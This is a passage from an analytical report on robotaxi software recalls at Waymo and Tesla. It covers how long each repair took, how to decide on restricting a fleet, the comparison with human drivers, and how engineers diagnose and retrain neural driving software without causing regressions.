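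The failures returned on 1 October, 98 days after freeway driving resumed. Rivers, citing the recall documents, reports three more closed-lane entries on 9 November, after the eight up to 6 November. These three therefore came after Waymo's software change of 6 November. The incident with three cars that Kelety dates to 5 November was probably among the first eight.

One car also tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly to hold back the freeway traffic behind them. The car used the shoulder until the officers blocked that too. The California DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones containing construction workers and equipment.

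Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide after the ban and filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. City driving continued as normal, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November, it still had no remedy and the ban remained in force.

The effect of the June repair is hard to measure. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was driving more in the autumn, and the first restriction had kept some cars off freeways in the spring. Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, so outsiders cannot compare the rates per mile. The three quiet months in between suggest that the new software helped in at least some situations.

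The autumn failures may also have a different cause. Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times, and the new recall includes sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not. The June update may have fixed the errors that engineers found but left others that still led cars into closed lanes. Construction workers face the same danger either way. If all of these events count as one repair, it had lasted 233 days by 30 November and was still unfinished.

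Waymo also reacted more slowly the second time. In May it restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area events. In the autumn, 36 days passed between the first entry and the change of 6 November, and the complete halt came only with the ban. The eight autumn entries were spread over five weeks and may have looked like isolated incidents, while the May problem was hard to overlook because seven cars went wrong on the same day.

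### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026 one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car, which moved forward into an intersection that looked clear and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, gives this account in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, its summary of Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. The Straits Times' shorter description agrees with it.

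Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, about 130 days after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The repair took 182 days, the longest of Waymo's three completed repairs, even though it was the only one for which Waymo reported a collision. The longest stage was the four months before installation, which the published accounts do not divide into diagnosis, software change and testing.

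One reason may be that the engineers had only one crash to work from. The failure required an officer, a moment when traffic hid the officer, and another vehicle arriving unseen. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 100 million miles during the 26 weeks of the repair, and no second collision of this kind appears in the accounts. However, cars may have failed to obey other officers without hitting anything, and those events would be much harder to find.

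Installation took about seven weeks, four times as long as in the school-bus repair. That is consistent with Waymo putting the correction into its normal releases instead of a hotfix, though the company has not said so. AutoSpies attributes the late recall partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Those discussions did not necessarily delay the software, because Waymo can install it before filing a recall.

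Neither account mentions an interim restriction, so at least part of the fleet apparently drove for six months with a known fault and no special limits. A restriction would have been hard to design because police officers often take over intersections without notice, for example after a crash or when the traffic lights fail.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must remain attentive. The cars shared a flawed method of ensuring this, which measured whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. Some drivers found it easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). NHTSA began investigating on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles parked on highways. The investigation focused on 322 crashes, and the agency sent investigators to at least 35 Tesla crashes in which 17 people died.

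Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, 851 days after the investigation began. It disputed NHTSA's conclusion that the driver monitoring was defective but agreed to strengthen it with a software update. The investigation was the longest stage for nearly every car. The crashes had started before the investigation began in August 2021, so the time from the first incident was even longer, but the recall documents do not identify the first crash.

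Installation was fast at first and then slowed. Tesla's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) show that 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 89.7%, had received the remedy as of the report for the first quarter of 2024. The share reached 97.6% two quarters later and 98.8% at the end of 2025, which left 23,728 cars without the remedy. Only 1,858 cars received it in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace repairing the rest would take about three more years.

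Receiving the software did not guarantee protection. NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, about four and a half months after Tesla's filing. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of concern and notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could be readily reversed by drivers. The 98.8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of cars in which the whole remedy is active, and Tesla's quarterly figures do not show how many owners switched on the optional part.

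NHTSA also tested updated cars. With the camera obscured, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is direct evidence of a gap in the remedy, because the comparison does not depend on how many miles people drove. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence because, without a crash rate for the same cars before the update, they cannot show whether the remedy reduced the danger.

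In the query, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had made related changes in other updates without including them in the recall. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or closed the query, so its 2024 doubts about the remedy remain its latest published position. It has not ruled that the recall was adequate or ordered Tesla to do more.

### Stage lengths

In three of Waymo's completed repairs, most of the time passed before the first car received the new software. Installation took up 16% of the total time in the construction-zone repair, 21% in the school-bus repair and nearly 30% in the hand-signal repair. But in the towed-pickup repair of 2023, installation took 23 of the 32 days, although it covered only 444 systems. Waymo later updated 3,871 systems in 13 days. Installation time evidently depends less on the number of vehicles than on how cautiously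 or urgently the company releases the software.

Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, but described the faults elsewhere in them. None of the three reports gives testing dates or the mileage needed to calculate a failure rate. In the construction-zone report, Waymo also mentions "other events" that contributed to its decision to restrict freeway driving, but doesn't say how many.

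The table times each repair from the first event in the manufacturer's account, except Tesla's, which it times from the start of NHTSA's investigation. The starting dates are the least certain part of these figures. If the Atlanta cases came from the same fault, the count for the school-bus repair would start in May 2025, and counting from the San Antonio incident of 4 April would add 16 days to the flood repair. The count runs to 30 November 2026 for Waymo's unfinished repairs and to the end of 2025 for Tesla's.

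| Repair | First event to first restriction | First event to start of installation | Installation | Total | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | None reported | 44 days | 12 days | 56 days | Noticing, diagnosis and software change: 38 days |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | Same day | No final fix reported | Not started, as far as is known | 224 days, unfinished | Developing the final fix |
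| Construction zones (26E035) | 9 days | 66 days | 13 days | 79 days | First restriction to start of installation: 57 days |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 36 days | No fix yet | Not started | 60 days, unfinished | First event to first restriction: 36 days so far |
| Police hand signals (26E087) | None reported | About 130 days | About 52 days | 182 days | Crash to start of installation: about 130 days |
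| Tesla Autopilot (23V838) | None reported | 851 days to the recall filing | 98.8% of cars after 750 days | 1,601 days, unfinished | NHTSA's investigation: 851 days |

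## Noticing a fault and restricting the fleet before the cause is known

Waymo restricted its fleet on the day that a creek swept away one of its cars, but in the autumn of 2026 it took 36 days to respond to the first entry into a closed lane. One likely reason is that the closed-lane fault was harder to notice, since the operator's records of a car driving smoothly between two cones may look like those of an ordinary trip.

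### Where the first sign comes from

Collisions are the easiest failures to notice because the car's sensors register the impact. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo told the regulator the same day, according to NHTSA (2026). Operators can also program their cars to flag hard braking, long stops or mismatches between the road and the map, and engineers then review the recordings.

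Such flags work only if the car's software detects a problem. In the school-bus fault, the software treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it on. The car had driven correctly by the software's criteria, so there was nothing to flag. The recording may still have shown the extended stop arm, but only in a few seconds of footage from millions of miles of driving. To find those seconds, engineers have to think of searching for cars that passed a bus with its arm out. Waymo evidently had some way of finding such cases, because it told NHTSA in its report that it found the first one through "field monitoring".

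Some errors are easier to search for than others. The car in San Antonio had detected the deep water before it drove in, so engineers could search for other cars that had done the same. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs, so a search for closures that cars had detected and ignored would have missed these cases.

Remote assistance leaves records too, but a wrong answer can hide a failure. After a worker wrongly told the Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, the log would have contained the question and the answer, but no sign that the answer was false. The NTSB noted that the bus had its own cameras for photographing vehicles that pass the stop arm. Operators can still learn from these records, for example by checking a sample of answers against the recordings or by looking for questions that many cars have started sending.

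Much of the remaining evidence comes from outside the company. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. He adds in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (2026) that in Atlanta, someone had to witness the failure. A city without cameras may therefore have just as many failures but almost no reports.

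Riders notice some failures that the software misses. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo car in May 2026 when it drove through a freeway construction zone, and he told CBS News that it sped up despite the signs and lights. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. But the cars in San Antonio and Austin were empty, so no rider could have reported them. Bystanders can sometimes report failures when there is no rider to do so. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reported that footage of a Waymo car trying to pass police cars that were slowing freeway traffic on 6 November circulated widely before California's freeway ban became public.

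### Telling a pattern from an odd event

Suppose a fleet normally passes one stopped school bus a week, and then passes four in a week. If such events happen at random, four or more would occur in about 2% of weeks. An operator that tracks 200 kinds of event at similar rates, and treats every such increase as a warning, would have about four false alarms a week. Engineers therefore also check whether the scenes resemble each other and whether the increase followed a new release.

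Koopman argues that an operator should already know whether a problem is old or new. If the problem is old, the operator has to explain why it did not act sooner. If a new release caused the problem, the miles the fleet drove on earlier software are weaker evidence that the current version is safe.

Engineers can replay the recording of one event through the same software release and see whether it makes the same mistake again. If it does so reliably, every car in the fleet would probably fail in that scene, because they all run that release, and engineers don't need to wait for a second event on the road. The replay doesn't show how often the fleet will meet such scenes.

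The more serious the possible harm, the less evidence an operator should require. Let P be the probability that an event comes from a shared fault, f the number of further failures expected if it does and the operator waits, s the average harm per failure, and C the cost of a restriction that would prevent them. Restricting the fleet is worthwhile if

P · f · s > C, or equivalently P > C / (f · s)

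Suppose that restricting the fleet does as much harm as one minor collision, and that waiting would allow five more failures if the fault is shared. If the average failure does a quarter as much harm as a minor collision, the operator should act once the probability of a shared fault reaches 80%. If the average failure does ten times as much harm as a minor collision, the threshold falls to 2%, and a single event can justify a restriction. Waymo's response to the flooded road fits this reasoning, since it acted after only one car ended up in deep water.

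Koopman also wants regulators to set a threshold. He suggests something like the points system for human driving licences, so that repeated dangerous violations would force a fleet to stop driving. The points would have to take mileage into account. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers as much distance in that week as a typical person does in 150 years, so a limit meant for one person would stop even a very careful fleet. But a limit per mile lets a bigger fleet endanger more people before it has to stop, so the most dangerous violations might need a fixed limit as well.

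### Four possible responses

An operator that suspects a fault can change nothing, restrict where or in what conditions its cars drive, disable one function, or stop the fleet.

Keeping a fleet in service makes sense if failures are rare and mild or a correction is days away. Waymo did so in Austin in late 2025, although the school district had asked it to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Its chief safety officer told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman lists two milder measures Waymo could have taken: putting safety drivers in the cars, or using school-bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses.

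A restriction on places or conditions leaves most rides unaffected, but the operator has to know which ones are dangerous. Withdrawing a function such as freeway driving requires less knowledge, because it is easy to tell whether a car is on a freeway. But it moves some rides to slower routes with more intersections and pedestrians. According to Kelety, Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its engineers still collect data.

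Stopping the fleet is the safest choice when the trigger could appear on almost any street. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco at about 11 a.m., after cars had become stuck in the water, one of them in a crosswalk (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later it paused service there at 4 a.m., before the next storm, to keep roads clear for emergency crews (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Waymo could decide on this later pause from the weather forecast alone, without first diagnosing the fault.

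The table compares the four choices for a fault like the one in construction zones, over a 28-day repair. The figures are based on 450,000 rides a week and ten failures if the operator does nothing, which is close to the rate of the 13 events in spring 2026. The other inputs are guesses that the restriction would prevent half the failures and eliminate 1% of rides, and that 10% of rides need a freeway.

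| Choice | Failures | Serious injuries if 1 failure in 100 causes one | Serious injuries if 1 in 10 does | Rides lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Restrict places or conditions | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 18,000 |
| Withdraw freeway driving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Stop the fleet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,800,000 |

One in ten is pessimistic. The public accounts mention no collision in any of the 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes in spring and autumn 2026. If those entries were independent, that record would be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry, but many collisions cause no serious injury.

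Stopping the fleet makes no sense for this fault, because withdrawing from freeways prevents the same failures at a tenth of the cost. The harder choice is between a restriction and withdrawal from freeways. At $15 a ride, withdrawal loses about $2.4 million more in fares than a restriction. That comes to $49 million for each serious injury avoided if one failure in 100 causes such an injury, and $4.9 million if one in ten does. An operator cannot know early on which rate is closer to the real one, and the cost per injury avoided also depends on how well the restriction works.

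### Why restrictions fail

Engineers restricting a fleet have to specify what triggers the fault before anyone has found its cause. Waymo designed its April 2026 measures after cars in Phoenix had entered construction zones through closed ramps. A month later, the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and entered by driving between cones. Waymo's report to NHTSA does not describe the April measures in detail, but if they focused on ramps and planned closures, they would have missed this second way in.

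The flood restriction had a similar gap, because it did not cover slower streets. Engadget reports that after an update meant to address the problem, a car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and Waymo had to pause service there. In San Francisco in November, some cars stopped in the water and blocked traffic. They may have stopped because of greater caution, though Waymo has not explained why.

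Even a correct description helps only if the operator knows where the trigger is at that moment. Contractors can start work early, move their cones overnight or close a lane after a crash before anyone updates the map. Floodwater can rise within an hour. If Waymo's description covers 70% of the dangerous situations and its maps and forecasts locate 70% of those in time, the restriction prevents only 49% of failures, roughly the half assumed in the table.

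A successful restriction also removes evidence about whether the fault remains. If cars stay away from construction zones, a month without failures does not show that they can now handle them. Testing with specialists behind the wheel can supply some of that evidence, but a few test cars encounter rare situations much less often than the whole fleet would.

### Koopman's case for an earlier stand-down

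In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), Koopman argues that Waymo made the same mistake with school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Each time, it kept operating after a quick fix that it said had handled the problem, and more incidents followed. He thinks a company that put safety first would have started investigating after the first construction-zone event, on 11 April, with a rapid process for standing down. Waymo's committee began to review that event on 20 April, after five more had occurred. He concludes more broadly that companies should not assume they can track every real-world hazard in real time.

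The Phoenix events support him on timing. People work on foot in construction zones, and cars arrive at freeway speed, so the threshold for acting should have been low. Withdrawing from freeways on 11 April would have prevented the five events of 19 April. If Waymo had then stayed off freeways until service resumed on 25 June, it would have avoided 12 of the 13 events but gone 75 days without freeway service. It actually halted freeway driving for 37 days from 19 May, in addition to the earlier restriction. But Waymo might have returned as soon as its cars could recognise ramp closure signs. The Bay Area failures could then have happened anyway, because engineers would not have discovered a second trigger just by having more time.

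His claim that three quick fixes failed in a row is weaker than it sounds. He describes a quick fix, then further incidents, then a recall, and that order fits the construction-zone case best. In the flood case, Waymo decided on a recall four days after restricting the fleet, before the service pauses in May. The sample is also selective, because quick fixes that work rarely make the news. The towed-pickup failure of 2023, for example, has no reported recurrence since Waymo's correction. Koopman raises the opposite possibility, that other quick fixes have failed without a news story or a recall. Only a full list of Waymo's fixes and their results could show which is more common.

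The events of autumn 2026 strengthened his argument in one respect, by showing that haste alone does not explain the failures. Waymo had by then installed what it considered a complete remedy, and its cars still entered closed lanes. According to CBS News, California's DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions.

Part of Waymo's defence is that it acted quickly, restricting freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events. In June it said it had done so voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators, as quoted in Phil and Junko, *Weekly News* (2026), a newsletter in which Koopman takes part. Waymo can also point to the absence of reported collisions, but on 20 April that was weak evidence, because six entries without a collision are compatible with a risk of nearly 40% per entry, even if all six were independent. According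 to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" in November, a description that is hard to reconcile with 11 closed-lane entries in 40 days.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's strongest argument against stopping a fleet is that people would then travel with more dangerous drivers. In an update on its safety record, Waymo estimated that at four million miles a week its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Stopping them for 28 days would then cause about 3.5 more such crashes, while the fault in the table would cause between 0.1 and 1 serious injury. By these estimates, stopping the fleet would be safer only if more than a third of the failures caused a serious injury.

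The figure of 3.5 is probably too high. It is based on average human drivers driving every mile that the robotaxis would have driven, but some riders would take a train or stay at home. Robotaxis also drive empty between rides, and people driving their own cars would not add those miles.

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is still strong. According to Waymo's safety page, the cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver in five cities up to June 2026, and had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. Waymo reports a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, so chance cannot explain the whole difference. The cars would be no safer than human drivers only if Waymo's estimate for human drivers were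 about 19 times too high.

Waymo produced most of this evidence itself, though outsiders can check parts of it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The research has passed peer review, and Waymo must report crashes to federal authorities, as Quartz (2026) notes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, but this does not by itself show that the cars are safer than people.

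Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives reductions of 86% and 90% when the comparison is with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, so the age of the vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage.

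Waymo's good safety record in cities does not show how it compares with human drivers on freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. In March 2026, Waymo described its human benchmarks as being for surface streets. Waymo also achieved its crash rate partly by sometimes keeping its cars off the road in storms, though this probably changes the averages very little.

An average can also hide a specific weakness. Waymo said that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimated that they committed perhaps ten times as many violations. Public figures don't clearly support either claim. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the estimated 42 million illegal passes of school buses a year amount to about one per 80,000 miles. Austin accounted for about 8% of Waymo's miles up to June 2026. If its share was the same in autumn 2025,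 the district's 1.5 violations a week come to about one per 100,000 miles. The two rates are too uncertain to rank, especially since the human figure comes from national surveys and the Waymo figure from cameras in one city.

A reader commenting on Koopman's article about the NTSB investigation asked whether it is worth accepting cars that are worse in rare situations if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. Waymo could largely avoid that trade-off for the construction-zone fault by withdrawing from freeways, which could stop the failures while keeping most of its cars' safety benefit on city streets.

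To justify staying on freeways after a first failure, Waymo would need to publish its freeway mileage, its failures per freeway mile before and after each fix, and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. It would also need to show what its riders do when they cannot get a Waymo. Many would probably take an Uber, so the most useful comparison is with ride-hailing drivers. Chen and Shladover compared crash rates for Uber and driverless Waymo cars in San Francisco in 2024, but the fleet has changed a lot since then.

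Koopman would need to show how often an early stand-down prevents later failures, including those with a different trigger, and how many suspicious first events turn out to be harmless. If only one in 50 comes from a serious shared fault, standing down every time would interrupt service 50 times for each such fault caught. That could still be worthwhile if each freeway withdrawal lasted a day or two while engineers replayed the recording, but hardly if each lasted 75 days.

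## Finding the cause in a learned system and changing it

Engineers who replay a recording may reproduce a car's mistake within minutes and still not know what caused it. In a conventional program they could trace the mistake to a faulty instruction, but in a neural network usually no single weight (one of the internal values that training adjusts) represents a school bus or a traffic cone. Engineers therefore study the learned parts mostly by experiment, changing an input or swapping a component, then rerunning the scene and comparing the results.

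### From a recording to a cause

Diagnosis starts with the logs. NHTSA's December 2025 questions to Waymo about school buses show what a useful log has to contain. The agency asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the software's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements. It also asked for the exact software version, the time of any request for remote assistance, and whether any part of the system was degraded.

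With these records, engineers can often narrow the search to one part of the software. If the log lists the extended stop arm among the detected objects, perception probably worked. If the software predicted that the bus would pull out while children were still boarding, the error is more likely to be in prediction.

Engineers next replay the event by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the software. This works until the software does something different from the real car, such as staying put where the car drove on. After that, the recorded images no longer match the simulated car's position, so engineers need a simulator that generates new sensor data and makes the other road users react. A failure in simulation may come from the simulator instead of the driving software.

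Engineers then alter one factor at a time. They might remove the other traffic, change the bus's lights or load an older release. A factor matters if the failure disappears when they change it and returns when they change it back. Testing ten yes-or-no factors this way takes 11 runs, including the original, whereas testing every combination takes 1,024. But when a failure needs two factors at once, removing either one makes it disappear, so engineers may mistake the first one they try for the whole cause.

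Searching the fleet's data for similar cases helps correct such mistakes. The search has to include encounters that went well, because a proposed cause should also explain why most cars did not fail. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate a failure rate from a list of violations. Engineers can have some confidence in a proposed cause once they can use it to predict which recorded scenes the system will fail to handle in a replay.

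### Two parts that failed together

Waymo designed its cars to move out of the way when they are holding up a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, this feature existed before the school-bus fault and had not previously caused it. With the new prediction method in the release of 20 August 2025, the software sometimes calculated that a car yielding to a school bus was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the car forward, past the stop arm.

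Neither part alone was enough to cause the failure. A wrong prediction about a bus does no harm if nothing acts on it, and the feature for clearing the way worked as long as the predictions were right. The table shows the four combinations. The bottom row is an inference from Waymo's description, because Waymo has not published tests with the feature switched off.

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
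|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way switched on | Car waits for the school bus | Car sometimes drives on too early |
| Clearing the way switched off | Car waits, but may hold up priority vehicles elsewhere | Car waits, but may hold up priority vehicles elsewhere |

Testing each part separately would probably have missed this fault. Testing every pair is a lot of work because a system with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and each pair can behave differently in different scenes.

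Waymo does not describe the experiments its engineers used to find the cause, but the method above would have found it. If they had replayed the 22 September event on the release before 20 August, the car should have waited, which points to something new in the August release. Restoring only the old prediction method would then have identified the change responsible. Switching off the old feature would also have made the car wait, so an engineer who tried that first might have blamed the feature alone.

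Waymo could have fixed the fault by reverting to the old predictions, but it would have lost whatever the new method did better. Removing the feature that clears the way for buses would have left cars blocking them. Waymo instead made cars prioritize staying put over clearing the way when a school bus has flashing lights or an extended arm.

This was probably the least disruptive choice, but it treats the consequence of the wrong calculation. Waymo's description of the remedy does not mention correcting the predictions, so the software may still calculate that a waiting car is in the way and act on that calculation around priority vehicles other than school buses. The new order of precedence also depends on the software recognising the lights or the arm. Waymo included other school-bus improvements in the same release, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much this change achieved.

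### The same symptom from other causes

Cars can pass a school bus illegally for reasons unrelated to priority vehicles. In the Atlanta case that led NHTSA to investigate, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, turned left around the front of it, and then passed the stop arm on the far side. The bus may have hidden the arm from the car at first, so a perception fault is at least as plausible as a wrong calculation about blocking the bus.

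The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained video of the six Atlanta cases, which shows a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times. A car that crosses the centre line may be treating the bus as an obstacle, such as a parked truck, instead of trying to clear its way. In Austin, the school district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all before passing. Stopping and then driving on fits Waymo's diagnosis well, but passing without slowing down does not, because the recall concerns cars that were stopped or stopping.

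Some of the Austin violations, like the earliest ones in Atlanta, may have happened too early for Waymo's explanation to cover them. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, had counted 19 violations by 20 November, roughly 13 weeks into the school year. If they were spread evenly over that time, about six came before 22 September, the date of the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault. But they may have been concentrated later in the autumn.

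### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The best publicly documented event happened nearly two months after every car had the hotfix. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, it occurred at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a five-lane road with no median. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side, which faces oncoming traffic. An empty eastbound Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

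Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The hotfix did not apply here because the software had stopped for the bus and, as far as the NTSB's account shows, had not calculated that it was in the way. In a replay, engineers could change the worker's answer to "Yes" and see whether the car stays stopped. If it does, the original answer was necessary for the failure, though this would not explain why the worker gave it or why the software needed an answer from a worker.

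The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence, and the article reports that the investigation is continuing. The worker may have made a careless mistake, had a poor view of the bus, or looked when a passing vehicle hid the arms. Better training would help if the worker was careless, and better video would help in the other two cases.

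Changing the software could help in all of these cases. If its own perception gives a high probability that a stop arm is extended, the software could ask a second worker before accepting a "No", or wait until the bus moves. One worker's mistake affects one car, but every copy of the software presumably has the same rule that a single answer is enough to send a car past a school bus, so the event may have exposed a shared fault after all.

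The same few people also answer questions from the whole fleet. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports Waymo's figure of about 70 assistance workers on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Half of them work in Arizona or Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The workers are not necessarily overloaded, because cars ask for help only occasionally. But a badly worded question or an unclear camera view would reach all of them and could lead them to give the same wrong answer many times.

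Physical tests had not exposed the problem. In early December 2025 the Austin district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to Hafezizadeh. A parking lot is suitable for checking whether the cars recognise different lights and stop arms, but less suited to reproducing a five-lane road on which other drivers keep passing the bus. School Bus Fleet reports that by March 2026 Waymo was working with the district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns. This suggests that Waymo still considered recognition part of the problem.

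### Four kinds of change

Once engineers find the cause, they can change the map or the operating limits, add a rule on top of the learned part, retrain a network on added examples, or replace it with a new model. The table gives estimated times for these changes, based on Waymo's repairs. Waymo has not said whether its construction-zone repair involved retraining, and the time for a new model is a rough guess.

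| Change | Time | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Map or operating limits | Same day (flooded roads, April 2026) | The fault remains, and the cars lose some routes or hours |
| Rule over the learned part | At most 35 days from diagnosis to first installation (school buses, 2025) | The rule may conflict with other rules or apply in the wrong scenes |
| Retraining on added examples | At most 28 days from the second freeway restriction, if Waymo retrained for construction zones in June 2026 | Other behaviour may change |
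| New model | Probably months | Any learned behaviour may change |

A map change is quick because it doesn't change the driving software. Waymo told NHTSA that on flooded roads, a car could slow down without stopping when it detected water that might be too deep. New maps and tighter weather limits kept cars away from some of that water but did not correct the faulty response. NHTSA still listed the permanent remedy as under development after every car had received these interim changes.

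Rules are easy to inspect, and engineers can switch them off if they cause trouble. They work best when the software already recognises the situation but responds badly, as it did with deep water. But a rule that begins "if a stop arm is extended" is only as reliable as the learned perception that detects the arm. Rules also accumulate, and each one creates more opportunities for faults like the school-bus one, which arose because a sensible rule received a new kind of input.

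The remedy that NHTSA described had to detect closed construction zones, so a rule alone was not enough. If a network cannot distinguish a closed lane from an open one, engineers usually have to train it on more examples of both.

Rare failures provide very few examples. The school-bus fault was cited so rarely that, at the same rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would need more than 11 years to collect 1,000 cited failures. Engineers therefore also use ordinary encounters with stopped buses, altered copies of the failed scenes, and simulated scenes. These are much easier to obtain, but the network may learn to handle the simulated scenes and still fail in real ones.

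### Why retraining is not local

Training changes weights that the network also uses in other scenes. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let L_a(θ) measure how wrong the network's output is in scene a, such as a stopped school bus. A basic training step changes the weights by −η∇L_a, where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇L_a is the direction in which the error grows fastest. The error in another scene b then changes by approximately

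−η ∇L_a · ∇L_b

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the error in scene b falls too. The error rises if they point in opposing directions and, to this approximation, stays the same only if they are at right angles. Training the network to wait longer for school buses could therefore make it wait behind a delivery van with its hazard lights on, although the engineers changed nothing specific to delivery vans.

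A regression is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Comparing the overall error rates does not reveal how many there are. Let E_old and E_new be the shares of test scenes that the two models get wrong, F the share that the new model fixes and R the share in which it regresses. Then

E_new = E_old − F + R

Suppose that the old model fails in 10,000 of a million test scenes and the new one in 8,000. The new model may have fixed 2,000 scenes and broken none, or fixed all 10,000 and broken 8,000 others. If the two models' errors were independent, there would be about 7,920 regressions, meaning scenes that the old model handled and the new one fails. There should be fewer in practice, because successive models usually share much of their training data and design, so their errors overlap.

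The August 2025 release introduced a fault that led to at least one citation per 1.2 million miles, in a situation that the previous software had apparently handled better. The new prediction method may still have improved the cars' driving on average. A failure this rare would hardly change that average, so engineers would have to count passes of stopped buses separately to detect it.

Developers can reduce regressions by continuing training from the old weights instead of starting again, and by mixing the new examples with a broad sample of the old ones. They can also penalise the new model for departing from the old model's output, but only in scenes that the old model handled correctly, so that the new model does not learn to copy its mistakes. Adjusting only a small part of the network limits the side effects but may not be enough to correct the fault. Averaging the outputs of several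 separately trained models makes individual errors less likely to appear or disappear from one release to the next, but requires more computing in every car.

None of these methods guarantees zero regressions, so engineers have to decide which regressions they can accept. A hundred unnecessary stops behind delivery vans may be acceptable if they prevent one illegal pass of a school bus. The same tradeoff could be a bad one on a freeway, where an unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision.

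### Automated search for failures

Simulated driving finds rare failures slowly if the scenes are chosen at random. To estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of ε, a developer needs about 1/(pε²) simulations. If a failure occurs in one scene in a million, estimating its probability to within about 10% takes about 100 million simulations.

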